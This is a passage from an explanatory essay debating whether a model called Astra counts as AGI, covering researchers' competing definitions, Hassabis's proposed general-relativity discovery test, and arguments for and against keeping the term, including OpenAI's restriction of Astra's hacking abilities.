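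Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much data the models consume. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. This standard resembles Chollet's but is stricter, since Chollet's test requires a machine to learn only as efficiently as people do. Current systems fail Bach's standard because of how they acquired their abilities, regardless of what they can do. This would matter little to an employer who only needed a job done well, but it would matter a great deal to a researcher who wanted to know whether a system could cope with a subject that nobody had written about.

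Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that models trained mainly on text lack a working understanding of the physical world. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which weakens the broader claim that such models cannot learn how an environment works. But those games are far simpler than the physical world, so success at them is little evidence that a machine would understand a real setting such as a crowded kitchen.

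ARC Prize, which ran the games, did not claim that Astra was AGI either. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. A set of tests could still support a conclusion about whether a system is AGI, as a medical diagnosis can rest on several results.

Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, told the Financial Times it was premature to say anyone had achieved it. Legg is a director of the institute, which publishes essays about AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to the essay, current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but the institute's directors expect those gaps to close soon.

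### Could it have discovered general relativity?

Some researchers think AGI should be able to make original discoveries. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 (1910 in Bauschard's account) and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the system would have roughly the knowledge he started from, including his theory of special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

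This test has a major advantage over ordinary benchmarks because the system's training data would not contain the answer. A model trained on the modern internet could repeat one of the many explanations of general relativity found there. The developers would need to filter the data strictly, because a scanned book from 1905 may come with an introduction from 1960, and one such page could reveal the theory.

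The wording of the question matters just as much. Testers who ask the system to "find a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity" have already told it which problem to work on and which theory to trust, whereas Einstein had to notice the problem himself. The testers also know the right answer, so they might unintentionally encourage a promising line of thought. A fair test would fix the instructions in advance and leave the system to work alone.

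Passing this test would be very strong evidence of scientific originality but weaker evidence of generality, since a system could invent a theory of gravity and still be very bad at comforting a friend. Failing it would show very little, because almost no physicist of 1911 could have done what Einstein did, and a system trained only on old books and journals would have far less text to learn from than today's models. The test is therefore too demanding for a definition based on typical people. It suits Hassabis's own definition better, because he requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, which include Einstein's.

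The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle the matter. Mathematicians had long agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important, so neither Claude nor Alpöge had to think of the question. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers invention the main remaining gap. According to Bauschard, Knoop thinks Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals in it, but that nobody has shown it can invent new concepts and research programmes.

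### Should people stop using the term?

It may be better to stop treating AGI as a milestone if careful people can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can define or measure it. Others accuse companies of liking the term because an undefined goal lets them always claim great progress.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise AI hype, argue that AGI is not a milestone because building it would not cause sudden change. They say the effects of a technology depend on how people adopt it, and adoption takes much longer than invention. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal, partly because the shared word creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things.

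Astra's release supports the case against treating AGI as a milestone, because OpenAI could choose its precautions without deciding whether the model was AGI. The company slowed the release to add safety testing after deciding that Astra might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold, and the company restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

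Defenders of the term can reply that a vague goal still helps organise research. Researchers who wanted to build thinking machines, when most of their field did not, came together under the name AGI without an exact definition. The DeepMind Institute now uses the term to gather essays on topics from safety to sharing the gains from economic growth, by writers who it says "will not always agree".

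A broad term can also help people prepare for effects that no specific threshold covers. Schools, for example, get no warning from a cybersecurity threshold. Bauschard, who writes about education, concludes that Astra is only "proto-AGI" but that schools should not wait for agreement on a definition, because a system could make their assumptions obsolete without meeting every definition.

This is a good reason to keep AGI as the name of a research goal and a subject of debate, but a much weaker reason to announce that AGI has arrived. Huang's post had more than ten million views by the next morning. A head teacher or safety official who read it learned nothing about what Astra could do. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) calls AGI a term of hype but keeps the word and proposes a new version of the Turing test. Anyone who wants to declare AGI could also propose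 a test and publish it before releasing the model.
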